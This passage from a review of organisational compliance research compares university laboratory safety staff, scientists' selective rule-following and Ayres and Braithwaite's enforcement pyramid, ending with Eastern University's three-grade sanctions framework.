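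*From Nudge to Culture and Back Again* (Huising and Silbey, 2018) lists the relational approach as only one of four levers for getting an organisation's members to comply. The others are nudges, which work on individuals; bureaucracy, which uses roles, rules and procedures; and culture, meaning shared assumptions and values. Eastern used at least two of these levers together, since the sticker was a bureaucratic rule and the coordinators produced it through relationships.

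In 2021 Huising and Silbey gave the name "accountability infrastructure" to the offices, roles, programmes and procedures that an organisation uses to comply with outside rules and standards. Eastern's management system is one example, and companies have others for privacy, risk and diversity. Huising and Silbey reviewed research on how such systems work from day to day and found plenty of evidence that staff work through problems by talking, as the coordinators did. They found much less evidence that organisations openly accept different methods in different units, and almost none that organisations test several methods and compare the results.

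One reason they suggest is that managers are unlikely to authorise local experiments or provide slack time for them. Others are that external reviewers tend to prefer one clear account of how an organisation complies, and that different standards for different groups can look unfair. Eastern fits this pattern better than the praise for local adaptation might suggest, since its coordinators examined a great deal of local variation and then asked for a single list.

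Talking about safety can also backfire. The 2021 review includes Rasmussen's study of a plant whose workers distrusted the official accident figures and began an "ugly list" of their own missteps and safety failures. They developed the list in meetings that managers had organised. According to Huising and Silbey, it ended up helping the company create a false impression of safety. To an outsider, these meetings could have looked much like the coordinators' weekly meetings.

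The most serious limitation is power. Huising and Silbey think both the new models of regulation and the philosophy behind them neglect it. They write that if people of higher status resist or reverse the decisions of the staff responsible for compliance, the whole structure becomes "window-dressing". The drain and corridor cases hardly test this, because the coordinators were helping people who already had a reason to listen. A researcher asked what could go down the sink, and the scientists in the crowded buildings wanted an answer before the city inspector came back. A professor who says "don't bother me" is a much harder case.

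## Regular presence, menial work and selective enforcement

Even professors who say "don't bother me" need someone to take away their radioactive waste. At Eastern, the health physicists collected it themselves, and while in the laboratory they looked around, chatted and corrected mistakes. The biosafety officers left such jobs to other people. Huising compared the two groups and concluded that menial work had given the health physicists what she calls relational authority, the capacity to get researchers to follow instructions voluntarily.

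### Two groups in the same 71 laboratories

Huising shadowed both groups five days a week for four months and helped them collect waste, deliver supplies and inspect laboratories. She then went back several days a month for 22 months. She conducted 61 interviews with specialists, coordinators and directors, and recorded 95 informal conversations. Her comparison uses the 71 laboratories that worked with both radioisotopes and biological materials, so the same researchers dealt with both groups.

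On paper, the groups were very similar. Both trained researchers, helped them obtain internal licences and had to keep them within the law. Most of the specialists had master's degrees, and a few had doctorates.

The radiation staff and the biosafety officers differed in how much of the work they did themselves. The radiation staff took what they called a "soup to nuts" approach, delivering disposal supplies, packing and shipping waste, and calibrating Geiger counters. At least once every two weeks they checked each laboratory for contamination, partly by wiping the floors and sinks and analysing the samples. The biosafety officers mainly reviewed research protocols and gave advice, and visited mostly for annual inspections and training. A contractor collected their needles and broken glass, the facilities department looked after the eyewash stations, and laboratories sterilised their own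 waste. The officers kept up with the science by reading journals and the laboratories' web pages.

Huising calls the low-skilled jobs "scut work", hospital slang for tasks that doctors could leave to less qualified staff. Sociologists who study professions have generally advised experts to hand such work to others, because doing it makes them look less expert. One man who lay under a bench to check a sink trap had a PhD in nuclear medicine, though a researcher who saw him there would probably not have guessed it.

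### From collecting waste to giving instructions

The menial jobs gave the radiation staff a reason to enter laboratories unannounced, and regular visits taught them how each one worked. A specialist with 40 years at Eastern watched for tension, because people who are about to publish or make a discovery tend to make mistakes. Laboratories that seemed tense got extra visits. The staff also learned who was new, who had slept through the training, who needed a threat and who only needed some teasing in front of colleagues.

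The biosafety officers knew the written protocols well but knew much less about daily lab work. When a graduate student asked one of them where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioisotopes, the officer gave the wrong answer, even after several clarifying questions. Another officer found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays and went straight to the PI about a "serious issue". The radiation staff raised such problems with the people in the lab, and they visited often enough to tell a single lapse from a habit.

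Because the radiation staff knew the laboratories, they also saw where they could help. They cleaned up small spills that researchers should have dealt with and took people to get medical care. Once, when an outside contractor would have taken days to come, the most senior staff member climbed into a vent room to change dirty exhaust filters that were interfering with several laboratories' fume hoods.

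At a biology department meeting about moving several laboratories, the professors spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to pay outside technicians and consultants to move their chemical and biological material. The biosafety officers would not move it themselves and did not trust graduate students to do it. A radiation specialist then said he could settle his part in less than five minutes. His group would survey, pack and move the radioactive material if the laboratories stopped using it two days beforehand. "You have got to promise me those two days," he told them. A professor and an administrator thanked him afterwards, and the professor became more welcoming when the specialist worked in his laboratory. The specialist had asked for a real safety measure when his help was most valuable to them.

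The radiation staff did another favour for a demanding professor who was losing space to building renovations. They lent him their own basement laboratory and moved his equipment. In return, he gave one radiation specialist information about his department and others that the specialist considered invaluable.

Favours like these made researchers depend on the radiation staff for practical help, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms, and also left them feeling indebted. Instructions came from someone who knew whether the laboratory could follow them and who would be back within two weeks to check. Huising admits that the resulting compliance was not truly voluntary, because the staff managed how researchers saw the relationship.

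### Needles and doors

A radiation specialist found a contaminated hypodermic needle in the trash, without a protective container. A researcher there said the laboratory had been told to do this, and complained that the training was confusing. He listened for several minutes, then told her that the laboratory had to move all the sharp objects from the trash bag to the right container. He left her the supplies and promised retraining, which his group provided within a week. Nobody made a formal record, and managers never heard about it.

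The biosafety officers responded to the same kind of mistake with written warnings after annual inspections. Their contractor required red boxes with plastic liners. Some laboratories used the wrong boxes, some let the boxes overflow, and in one case students were throwing their garbage into them. Researchers got little help with their confusion, particularly about needles that had touched both chemicals and biological material.

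A junior biosafety officer had discovered several new laboratories through the collection of waste boxes. When the contractor found a box outside a laboratory that had never produced such waste before, the officer went to visit. A senior colleague saw no need for this, since laboratories were required to register. I think this is the best safety argument for menial work in the study, because an unregistered laboratory won't appear on anyone's inspection list.

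Radiation specialists and biosafety officers both required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and to lock them when nobody was inside. Researchers hated the rule. One said it would mean closing the doors about 40 times a day, and that opening them with chemicals in hand made a spill more likely. When a radiation specialist found a door open, he listened to the whole room complain, agreed that the rule was a nuisance and said it applied anyway. A researcher promised to try. "I'm watching you," the specialist said with a grin, and over the next two days he put his head round the door and waved. His sympathy was credible because he had to get his own carts through the same doors. The biosafety officers reprimanded people about doors once a year and never learned why researchers objected to the rule.

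### How complaints cost the biosafety officers their work

During the fieldwork, researchers raised seven complaints about the radiation staff and 13 about the biosafety officers. The radiation staff settled all seven inside the laboratory. The biosafety officers settled two, and researchers took the other 11 to managers. Researchers complained to or about both groups over many of the same subjects: slow licensing, needle disposal and closed doors.

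Managers had their own reasons for wanting to hear these complaints. Eastern's new management system depended on the specialists writing down what they knew, and both groups refused. Huising (2014), in *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes*, calls this a control paradox, because managers need experts to explain the knowledge that gives the experts control. At Eastern, people in the new roles got around this through what Huising calls censure episodes. They took long-standing and largely successful practices one at a time and relabelled them as problems, which opened each practice to questioning.

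When coordinators asked which regulation required closed doors in biological laboratories, the biosafety officers admitted that none did and that they had made the rule on their own professional judgement. The dispute led to a seven-page procedure, and the university replaced every "Door must be closed" sign on laboratories at the second of the four biosafety levels. One officer said that this "undercut our authority."

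Managers also made the officers write procedures for treating waste, moving laboratories and rating risks. Once a procedure was written, a department could oversee the work without the officers. The coordinators used their sticker to answer one of the disputed questions, which was what could go down the drain. Managers then handed the disposal of biological needles and glass to the radiation staff, who accepted it in return for more people and money.

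Some of this was an improvement for researchers. One laboratory manager had left a 90-minute briefing from a biosafety officer with 19 things to do and no written instructions. He needed a written procedure. Before the new system arrived, the two ways of working had produced no difference in recorded accidents or failures. The number of complaints that reached managers therefore reflects how well each group protected its own position more than how safe the laboratories were.

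### What staff overlook, fix or insist on

The radiation staff enforced rules selectively. One of them said that if you find a coffee cup in the trash, "you don't take it too far." They often cleaned up small spills themselves. But they insisted on the right container for contaminated needles, a locked freezer for radioisotopes and a closed door, and they came back to check.

Safety staff rarely changed the rules for anyone. They mainly offered scientists labour, patience and silence towards managers, and in return they got information, cooperation on serious hazards and few complaints. "If you find something in a lab, you fix it," one explained. "No one complains." An inspector who reported every minor violation, such as a coffee cup in a lab, would have nothing to offer in exchange for getting a freezer locked.

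Huising likens these accommodations to the "indulgency pattern" that the sociologist Alvin Gouldner found in a factory. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* recounts how a lenient manager there gave workers freedom and forgave them for breaking various rules. The working climate changed sharply when a strict successor took over. A laboratory's unwritten understanding with one radiation specialist might likewise end when that specialist retires.

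Selective enforcement can also be unfair. Two laboratories with the same fault may get different treatment because a specialist likes one of them or needs something from it. The professor who borrowed the basement laboratory was one of the more demanding professors, and a quieter colleague might never have asked for it. Tailoring enforcement to each laboratory also makes practices less uniform, and DCHAS's *Constructing Consequences* (2021) reports that lack of uniformity was the EPA's main complaint.

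Quiet corrections can hide repeat offences too. The radiation staff told each other which laboratories were troublesome, but a dean needs more than office talk to discipline a professor. If five specialists each fix the same fault and nobody writes it down, the professor can truthfully say the record is clean. Staff could reduce this risk by fixing minor faults on the spot and recording only the serious or repeated ones, although researchers might then tell them less.

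The most worrying possibility is capture, in which overseers come to serve the people they oversee. After the meeting about moving laboratories, the radiation specialist was told he was "the only one who ever sticks up for us." In the later *Professional Authority*, Huising (2023) argues that authority depends on getting results, preferably in ways that save clients time, money and discomfort. Safety rules often take up researchers' time and money and cause them discomfort. Nothing in the Eastern study suggests that the radiation staff ignored a serious hazard to please a professor, but a system of unrecorded favours would make such a case hard to find.

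The radiation staff's skill at calming people down also protected their own rules from review. Complaints about the biosafety officers' door policy revealed that no regulation required it. The radiation staff had a similar policy and heard similar objections, but managers never got the chance to examine theirs.

### Other explanations for the difference

Huising considers whether the materials explain the result. She judges the known risks broadly similar, and points out that some biological dangers are less well understood, which should have helped the biosafety officers' claim to authority. But a radiation specialist with a Geiger counter can show a researcher at once that a container is contaminated, whereas a biosafety officer has no comparable device for a bacterium on a bench. Having better evidence to show people may explain some of the radiation staff's success.

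The law may matter more than the study allows. Huising treats the two groups' legal mandates as the same, but radiation work falls under a government licence, which gives the radiation safety officer legal powers, while most biosafety rules are conditions of funding. Researchers may have listened to a friendly health physicist partly because they knew about those legal powers.

Workload is another possible explanation. Well over 200 laboratories at Eastern used biological materials, compared with well over 100 that used radioisotopes. Restricting the comparison to the 71 laboratories the two groups shared keeps the clients the same, but it doesn't remove the difference in total workload. Visiting 200 laboratories every two weeks would take more than 5,000 visits a year, about twice as many as for 100. Huising replies that each group chose its method when it had only a handful of laboratories,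 the radiation staff in 1949 and the biosafety officers in 1977, and that the university was willing to pay for either approach. This is a good answer to the claim that workload caused the original choice, but a weaker one to the claim that it later made the choice hard to reverse.

Biosafety work can be hands-on. Gillum, whose essay appeared in Issues in Science and Technology, did plenty of practical work as a biosafety officer. Huising found that both kinds of group divide their work differently at other universities.

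The study compared only two groups, so it cannot separate the effect of menial work from the groups' other differences, including their founders' personalities. Huising also looked for an explanation after noticing the difference in complaints, so the observations that support her theory are the same ones that suggested it. A stronger test would be to have a biosafety group start collecting its own waste and see whether researchers' behaviour changed. Her account is still plausible, because the detailed episodes show the radiation staff using what they had learned on their rounds.

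### Empty laboratories and an audience of peers

Safety practitioners and researchers who discussed the paper had mixed reactions. In DCHAS's published notes, *Scut Work and Safety Roles in the Lab* (2020), one participant commented "Good in theory, but not in reality", while another found the conclusion not at all surprising. A former safety officer had knocked on laboratory doors and often found nobody there, or one person who knew only about their own work. Graduate students do much of their research outside business hours, when safety staff have gone home. Participants also said that large departments used to have career technicians who stayed for about 20 years and often looked after safety, but that these jobs disappeared with budget cuts after 2008. Without them, a safety officer has to keep building relationships with students who soon leave.

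One participant described an easier way to learn how researchers think. Researchers in a training session tried to find at least ten things wrong with a badly arranged fume hood, and they struggled even though there were plenty. A safety professional who listened to them found their conversations surprising and very useful.

Research on emergency services also raises doubt about whether private correction works. *Status–Authority Asymmetry between Professions* (Karunakaran, 2021) reports a 24-month study of 911 dispatchers, who have authority over police officers on certain tasks but lower status. Dispatchers who privately adjusted the work for officers or reported them to supervisors did not get more compliance. Those who succeeded mentioned an officer's lapse, usually as a joke, on a channel the whole unit could hear. Officers then corrected themselves because their peers' trust was at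 stake.

This only partly conflicts with Huising's emphasis on sparing people embarrassment. The radiation staff also teased researchers in front of their colleagues, and the specialist who said "I'm watching you" said it to a researcher in a room full of people. Public teasing may explain some of the compliance that Huising attributes to favours and sympathy. It is harder to use on PIs than on students, who work beside their peers, because a PI's peers run other laboratories and a safety specialist rarely has them all in one room.

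## How scientists decide which safety rules to follow

Scientists police one another too, and they take some safety rules much more seriously than others. To find out which, Joelle Evans spent 17 months in a US university laboratory that studies blood diseases and cancer, which she calls "Med Laboratory". She visited about two and a half days a week, followed people at the bench as a newcomer would, and asked how they protected themselves. The laboratory had one PI, 17 postdoctoral researchers, four PhD students and 20 technicians. A senior scientist called Walter supervised day-to-day safety.

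In *Co-Opting Regulation*, Evans and Silbey (2021) identified 230 "safety events" in the notes and interviews, such as spills, inspections, arguments about how to handle something, and routine careful work. From these they drew 33 recurring practices and compared each one with the regulations and the university's rules. In *Why is Regulatory Compliance So Difficult?*, a set of slides for the American Chemical Society, Silbey (2022) calls the 33 practices "safety events", which makes the study look smaller than it was.

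### Four kinds of risk

Safety law deals mainly with risks to people's bodies and to the environment, meaning both the building and the world outside it. The scientists recognised these risks but also worried about damage to their experiments, since bacteria that would make nobody ill can ruin weeks of work. They worried too about damage to relations among colleagues, which Evans and Silbey call "sociality". They shared rooms and equipment, and had to trust each other to clean up after handling something dangerous.

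A rule that reduces one risk can increase another. Scientists were supposed to wear gloves when carrying cells, but university policy banned gloves in elevators and other common spaces, where they could spread contamination. Walter wondered whether to keep one glove on to hold the cells and take the other off to press the elevator button. Calling the safety office about a spill can also hurt a scientist's standing, because work stops and everyone learns who caused the spill and couldn't handle it. Laboratory members often cleaned up spills themselves.

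The way scientists treated each of the 33 practices varied with the risks they saw in it. They expected everyone to follow 15 of them every time, and they saw all four risks in each of these. Where the law had no rule for such a hazard, the laboratory made one. For example, anyone who wanted to work with the laboratory's most feared virus first had to speak to one of two experienced colleagues. When scientists saw fewer risks, they followed six legal requirements case by case and developed nine practices of their own where regulations gave no specific instructions. They met the last three requirements mainly when an inspector was coming.

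### A logbook, a lab coat and a bottle of phenol

One of the strict rules required anyone who used radioisotopes to record in a logbook how much they used and threw away, and to confirm that they had checked themselves and their equipment for contamination. A postdoctoral researcher named Praveet found a radioactive spill in an oven that he had bought with his own grant and lent to colleagues. Nobody had signed the log since his last entry. He emailed the whole laboratory, asking the person responsible to come forward before he raised it at the next day's meeting. Several colleagues started wearing their radiation badges even when they weren't working with radiation. The culprit eventually admitted it, and got a lecture from Walter and another round of training.

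Walter thought this isotope could cause a burn at most. He was more upset that someone careless had left a mess for others. The law requires the log so that the university can account for its radioactive material, but the scientists used it to hold one another responsible. They were "strict" in the sense that they treated breaches as serious, though breaches still happened.

Lab coats were the clearest example of case-by-case compliance. Regulations required them for most work with chemicals and biological material, but experienced scientists wore one only for work they considered especially dangerous, and colleagues who saw the coat kept their distance. Someone who wore a coat all day gave no such warning and looked like a beginner. In *Resisting or governing risk?*, Evans (2014) describes two students and a technician in the same laboratory who wore theirs all the time and put up with the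 sarcasm. One of the students called the group "the lab coat gang".

The senior scientists' reasoning is only partly convincing. A sign on the bench could warn the neighbours just as well, and a coat also protects its wearer from unexpected splashes. Walter seems to have seen the problem, because he made newcomers without coats stop work and put one on. Sam, a postdoctoral researcher, made the better complaint that some people put on the gloves and coats required for virus work, then carried tubes of virus across the laboratory to shared centrifuges, where they could spill.

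The laboratory relied on its own techniques to deal with toxic vapours. Phenol chloroform should be handled under a ventilated hood, but Med Laboratory had only one chemical hood, where it also stored hazardous waste. The university's written procedure required users to keep liquid phenol "tightly closed", but didn't explain how to do this while filling dozens of tubes. A technician named Emily added the pure phenol in the hood and did the next step, with diluted phenol, at her bench. She held the pipette in her left hand and opened and closed each tube with two fingers of her right, so that little vapour escaped. This protected her and her neighbours without slowing a job that already took all day.

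Techniques like this are easy to forget. A postdoctoral researcher taught a technician named Max to dissect mouse embryos in separate droplets of salt solution, which kept the samples clean and produced very little waste. Max forgot, filled the whole dish instead, and threw the bloody liquid into a bin for sharp objects.

People followed some rules mainly to satisfy inspectors, including a fire regulation requiring 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling. Walter kept a ruler marked at 18 inches and checked the shelves with it before each inspection, but the clutter gradually came back afterwards. He suggested that inspections every three or six months, instead of once a year, would get the laboratory cleaned more regularly.

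The close match between risks and behaviour may partly reflect how Evans and Silbey identified risks. They counted a risk as present when laboratory members acknowledged it, and people who already enforce a rule can easily think of reasons for it. They also drew the pattern from the same 33 practices they used to support it, all in one laboratory. A stronger test would be to have scientists elsewhere rate the risks covered by a new rule before it took effect, and then observe whether they followed it.

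### Threat, ally or obstacle

Scientists also judge the people who enforce the rules. Gray and Silbey found that people in universities, a steel plant and trucking saw regulators, including their own organisation's safety staff, as a threat, an ally or an obstacle. Researchers interviewed 281 people at the universities. Gray spent five months as a production worker in the steel plant, a unionised workplace in Canada, where they count 210 interviewees. He also interviewed 158 truck drivers from 68 companies at three truck stops in Massachusetts and Connecticut.

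People with little control over their work tended to see inspectors as a threat. When outsiders toured a steel plant, the floor was clean and the machines had their safety guards on, but the guards were off again the next day. University laboratories also cleaned up before inspections, sometimes so frantically that people poured incompatible chemicals into one container and caused noxious fumes or small explosions.

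More independent experts, who rarely met a regulator, tended to see regulation as an obstacle. Professors, who had little reason to fear an inspector, usually saw it this way. Truck drivers complained that their 14-hour limit kept running while they waited at loading docks. Because an inspector could also take away their licence, many saw regulation as both an obstacle and a threat, and falsified their logbooks.

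Regulators became allies mainly through repeated contact. Eastern's safety managers met the EPA's lawyers more often than the consent decree required, asked them about different ways to comply, and joked with them about arrogant professors. The university's attorney rarely spoke to the EPA outside the formal meetings and stayed hostile for years.

Gray and Silbey rated the main groups at universities as follows:

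| Position | Expertise | Autonomy | Contact with regulators | View of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | High | High | Low | Obstacle |
| Postdoctoral researchers | High | Medium to high | Low | Obstacle or threat |
| Graduate students | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Threat, ally or obstacle |
| Technicians | Low to high | Low | Low | Threat |
| University safety officers | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Ally |

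The only people in the table with frequent contact are safety officers, whose job is compliance, so these ratings may reflect the job rather than the contact. Some students and postdoctoral researchers who met inspectors more often came to see them as allies, but they may have sought out the inspectors because they already cared about safety. Gray and Silbey only hypothesize that how people see regulators affects whether they comply.

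Junior people may want a rule but lack the power to get others to follow it. Gray and Silbey discuss Kellogg's study of two hospitals that were supposed to cut trainee surgeons' working weeks from 120 hours to 80. First-year trainees in both hospitals wanted the change, but only one hospital achieved it. Staff of different ranks there could discuss the new rules in places such as lunchrooms. The regulations also supported the lab coat gang, but people followed the senior scientists' example.

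### Biologists and chemists

Professors of equal rank can still respond very differently. Silbey compared Eastern's biology and chemistry departments, which together produced about 70% of the university's hazardous waste. Her team had expected responses to vary with a laboratory's level of risk, its past record or how its PI ran it, but had not expected the two departments to differ.

The biologists said their students had no time for the new safety system. One asked at a meeting why the department didn't just refuse, and the others laughed. Once the university offered to pay for coordinators, the biologists wanted theirs to have the central administration's authority, because a departmental employee could hardly tell a senior professor that a laboratory was dirty. The chemists said they already handled safety, and did it better. After OSHA's 1990 laboratory standard, they had set up unannounced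 inspections of every research group twice a year, each by a professor and a graduate student. They insisted on a coordinator from inside the department. As a compromise, each department's coordinator was given a partner in the central office.

Silbey gives three reasons for the difference. First, chemists have designed laboratories around fumes and fire for centuries, and they send students into an old industry with strict safety habits. One chemist said the department didn't want to be embarrassed when its graduates went to DuPont. Second, biology laboratories have permanent managers and technicians who can take over safety work, while Eastern's chemistry laboratories had almost none. Third, chemists study the reactions themselves, while biologists often use them as ready-made tools.

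The difference may extend beyond Eastern. Silbey's team surveyed safety managers at several hundred universities and got 177 responses. Safety procedures were more firmly part of laboratory routine where the chemistry department was heavily involved in safety policy, regardless of what the biologists did.

Yet inspections at Eastern eventually found about the same number of problems in each department. If seeing safety as part of science were essential for compliance, the chemists should have done better. Handing the work to a coordinator seems to have worked about as well, at least for the things inspectors check. Silbey calls the comparison a natural experiment, but the administrators accommodated both departments, so it cannot show what would have happened if they had refused.

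### Making a rule useful to the experiment

Safety officers can more easily persuade scientists to follow a rule if it also protects the experiment. Med Laboratory's scientists carefully cleaned and ventilated their hoods before and after use. Several told Evans that they weren't worried about bacteria making them sick, but were very worried about bacteria getting into their cells. An officer who wants scientists to clean their hoods should probably first explain that it keeps bacteria out of the cells.

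Scientists are also more likely to follow a rule if a respected scientist argues for it. Evans describes a postdoctoral researcher who wanted colleagues to clean the five safety cabinets in a shared room, as the regulations required. She volunteered to clean the most dangerous one herself, which let her present the job as expert work instead of bureaucracy. When postdoctoral researchers enforced official rules in this way, their colleagues directed their annoyance at the university. A safety office can therefore make its rules easier for scientists to enforce by accepting the blame for them.

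Scientists can also use their own interests as an argument against oversight. One biologist told Silbey that government spot checks on research animals were a waste because nobody cared more about keeping the animals healthy than the PI, whose experiments depended on them. He was probably right about the animals, but a PI who keeps them healthy can still leave waste bottles uncapped.

### Harm to people outside the laboratory

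This approach is weakest for hazards that affect outsiders but not the experiment. Solvent poured down a drain may pollute a river without affecting anyone's results, and the person who poured it will probably never meet the people downstream. Colleagues also have little reason to object. Evans and Silbey found that threats to the environment were "not always a central concern" for the scientists, although they considered it good practice to limit the spread of hazardous materials.

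Silbey's slides list only environmental risks for the three rules that people followed mainly to satisfy inspectors. But those rules concern misplaced chemicals, storage near the ceiling and blocked corridors, which mostly endanger people in the building, so they are weaker evidence about how scientists treat risks to outsiders than the slides suggest. Eastern's history is more relevant, because the university had a very good record on OSHA's worker-protection rules when the EPA found its many, mostly minor, environmental violations.

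People outside the laboratory benefit when a hazard also frightens the scientists inside it. Med Laboratory's most feared virus could infect humans, with unknown effects. Scientists who used it put a sign on the door, told their colleagues aloud, and repeated the warning if anyone didn't nod. Slow harms inspire much less fear, even when scientists are the likely victims. The chemistry department's safety officer at Eastern said people struggle to weigh a possible cancer in thirty years against an inconvenience today. If a stranger would get the cancer, the safety office usually needs an outside penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a grant, to persuade scientists to comply.

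## Escalating sanctions and the enforcement pyramid

A fine or the loss of a grant influences scientists only if they believe that someone will impose it. Government regulators have the same problem with companies. Ayres and Braithwaite's influential answer, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), was that a regulator should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company keeps refusing to comply. They called this sequence an enforcement pyramid.

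Regulators and scholars had long argued over whether companies obey only when they fear punishment or also respond to gentle persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each side was right about some people some of the time, and that the useful question was when to punish and when to persuade.

### Six steps

Their example pyramid has six steps. The regulator first tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution. After that it temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the company's licence, and finally it revokes the licence. The bottom of the pyramid is wide because most enforcement should happen there. The steps differ between industries, and a regulator can move back down once a company starts to comply.

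Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, which begins with self-regulation. If that fails, the government can require each company to write its own rules. The government then approves those rules and enforces them if the company doesn't. The EPA's settlement with Eastern University came close to this arrangement, since Eastern designed its own management system under a decree that a court could enforce.

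### Why start with persuasion?

Persuasion takes fewer resources than punishment. A mining inspectorate that punishes every violation will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment can also turn a willing person into an opponent. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who has misunderstood a rule and claimed too large a deduction. If the auditor treats him as a cheat, the taxpayer stops thinking about what he owes and concentrates on winning. He is more likely to apologise and pay if the auditor treats him as a responsible citizen who made a mistake.

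Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite often saw a coal mine's safety director or a nursing home's head nurse take the inspector aside to explain that head office had refused to pay for a safety improvement but would pay if the inspector insisted. Inspectors who arrived looking like tough enforcers learned little. Eastern's radiation specialists also learned about laboratories by being pleasant to have around.

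But a company that cares only about money will exploit a regulator who never punishes. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both fight, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. The company can comply or evade, and the regulator can be flexible or strict. If the company evades and the regulator is strict, they end up in lawsuits that cost each of them more than cooperation would.

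When a regulator and a company deal with each other repeatedly, the regulator can use a strategy called tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates first, punishes the company as soon as it evades, and forgives it once it complies again. An honest company is never punished, and one that always evades can exploit the regulator's goodwill only once. The strategy is also simple enough for the company to recognise. Ayres and Braithwaite thought it would suit people like Smith too, because it begins by trusting them.

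### Why the top has to be credible

A regulator whose only sanction is drastic may be unable to use it. If it can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, the public will accept this only for the most extraordinary offences, and the station's owners know it. A university would have the same problem if it could only tolerate a professor's violations or dismiss the professor.

Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate this with five offences of increasing seriousness and a regulator with only two sanctions, which suit the third and fourth offences. The regulator has no acceptable way to punish the two mildest offences, and the worst one may earn the company more than either sanction would cost. Three more sanctions would fill the gaps and make the company's calculations harder, because it would have to guess which of the five the regulator would use.

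Intermediate steps also discourage delay. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Langbein and Kerwin, who found that companies may delay complying even when compliance would be worth its cost, because bargaining postpones the expense and may reduce it. Rising penalties and more frequent inspections can cancel that advantage.

A severe last step then gives everyone a reason to settle on a lower one. Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to need the top sanction less often the harsher it was. Their evidence came from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, some of which they called "benign big guns". These agencies had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, and hardly ever used them. But the study could not measure which agencies achieved their goals, and an agency might also leave its powers unused because it is afraid of the industry. Braithwaite (2014)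 later restricted the claim in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, citing research that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle. He also cited research that a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective, which suggests that a harsher last resort can weaken the side that has it.

People's beliefs about the sanction at the top of the pyramid may matter more than the sanction itself. Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors, who threatened prosecution even though it led to trivial fines. They exaggerated the consequences, talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and tried to make compliance seem inevitable. Bluffing takes little effort, but a single determined opponent can expose it. A safety office that hints at closing a laboratory takes the same risk, because a professor can ask when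 the university last closed one.

### Does responsive regulation work?

The results so far are mixed. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a summary of a systematic review, covers 24 cases in which researchers directly assessed responsive regulation. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, either there was no difference or the outcome depended on how inspectors applied it or on other reforms. Researchers quantified the improvement in only half of the successful cases.

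Regulators seldom seem to do what the theory recommends. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker measured how businesses perceived a regulator's reactions during investigations. They found little tit-for-tat, and a small amount of evidence that, where it did occur, it changed businesses' behaviour but not their attitudes to compliance. In another article, on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that only a minority of businesses saw the regulator as responsive, and that businesses which saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better.

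Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, give several reasons why regulators stay on the lower steps of the pyramid. They may lack money, evidence or political support, or fear how businesses will react. Sometimes the law gives them no suitable sanction between a warning and a penalty too severe to use. University safety offices have most of these problems, and they also usually need somebody else to impose the sanction.

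Baldwin and Black also describe cases where gradual escalation is the wrong approach. A regulator controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may have to begin near the top of the pyramid, and laboratories need some way to stop dangerous work at once. In some industries, regulators deal with the same firms too rarely for tit-for-tat to work. Moving back down the pyramid can also be hard, because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on. Professors often stay at one university for decades, so a safety office deals with them repeatedly, but their resentment of a punishment can also do harm for years.

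They also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that it is unfair to base the regulator's response on cooperation. A helpful company that caused widespread harm may be punished lightly, while a stubborn one is punished severely for something trivial.

Braithwaite accepted part of this criticism. According to Baldwin and Black, he later recommended that regulators still begin by negotiating, but then keep negotiating only with virtuous companies, use deterrence against calculating ones, and stop incompetent or irrational ones from operating. This helps only if the regulator can tell which kind of company it is dealing with. A safety officer may not know whether a professor who ignores emails is defiant, busy or confused.

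Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argued that people had reduced a broad theory to its pyramid. In his view, practitioners liked the pyramid because it endorsed the professional autonomy they wanted, and scholars then neglected the moral and political questions that Ayres and Braithwaite had thought central. Braithwaite (2013), in *Relational republican regulation*, replied that the theory is mainly about finding ways to make regulation more relational when it matters. He also accepted that his later writing had given too little prominence to the theory's political values, above all the aim of reducing domination. His reply brings the theory closer to what Eastern's coordinators were doing but makes it harder to test, because good relationships are much harder to count than warning letters.

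### Eastern's three grades

Eastern had to write its own enforcement pyramid because the consent decree required its manual to describe the possible consequences of breaking procedures and the incentives for following them. Huising and Silbey report that the first draft had two pages on consequences. The final version was twelve pages long and took hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, the university's attorney, safety staff, laboratory managers and professors. Five of those pages list who is responsible for what. Most of the other additions are qualifications and guiding principles.

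The framework divides incidents into three grades:

| Grade | What it covers | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unintentional, isolated lapse with no harm and no immediate risk | Discussion or an oral warning; help from the coordinator or the department's safety committee; retraining or a new protocol |
| Moderately serious | An unintentional failure that recurs to a limited extent, or an isolated incident that poses a moderate immediate risk | An oral or written warning; review by peers; a written plan for correction; suspension of the activity until the plan is ready or complete |
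| Very serious | A persistent or extensive failure, or an isolated incident that is intentional, does significant harm or poses a significant immediate risk | Peer review and a written plan; an appearance before a university committee; limits on buying or using materials; suspension of research funds; closure of the laboratory; suspension or dismissal |

The committee struggled to decide what counted as "minor". Two administrators compared a coffee cup in the trash by the door with a half-drunk one on the counter. John Butts, the facilities coordinator, argued that clutter could be dangerous, because a motor in his laboratory had melted and dripped hot plastic inches from some packing material. Heinrich Doty, a professor, warned the others against becoming "hygiene police", since some students just live with more clutter.

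These grades avoid some of the problems with a strict pyramid. A single dangerous incident can go straight into the top grade, so enforcement doesn't have to begin with an informal talk. Harm and intent also affect the grade, so a professor can't get a serious accident graded as minor by cooperating afterwards.

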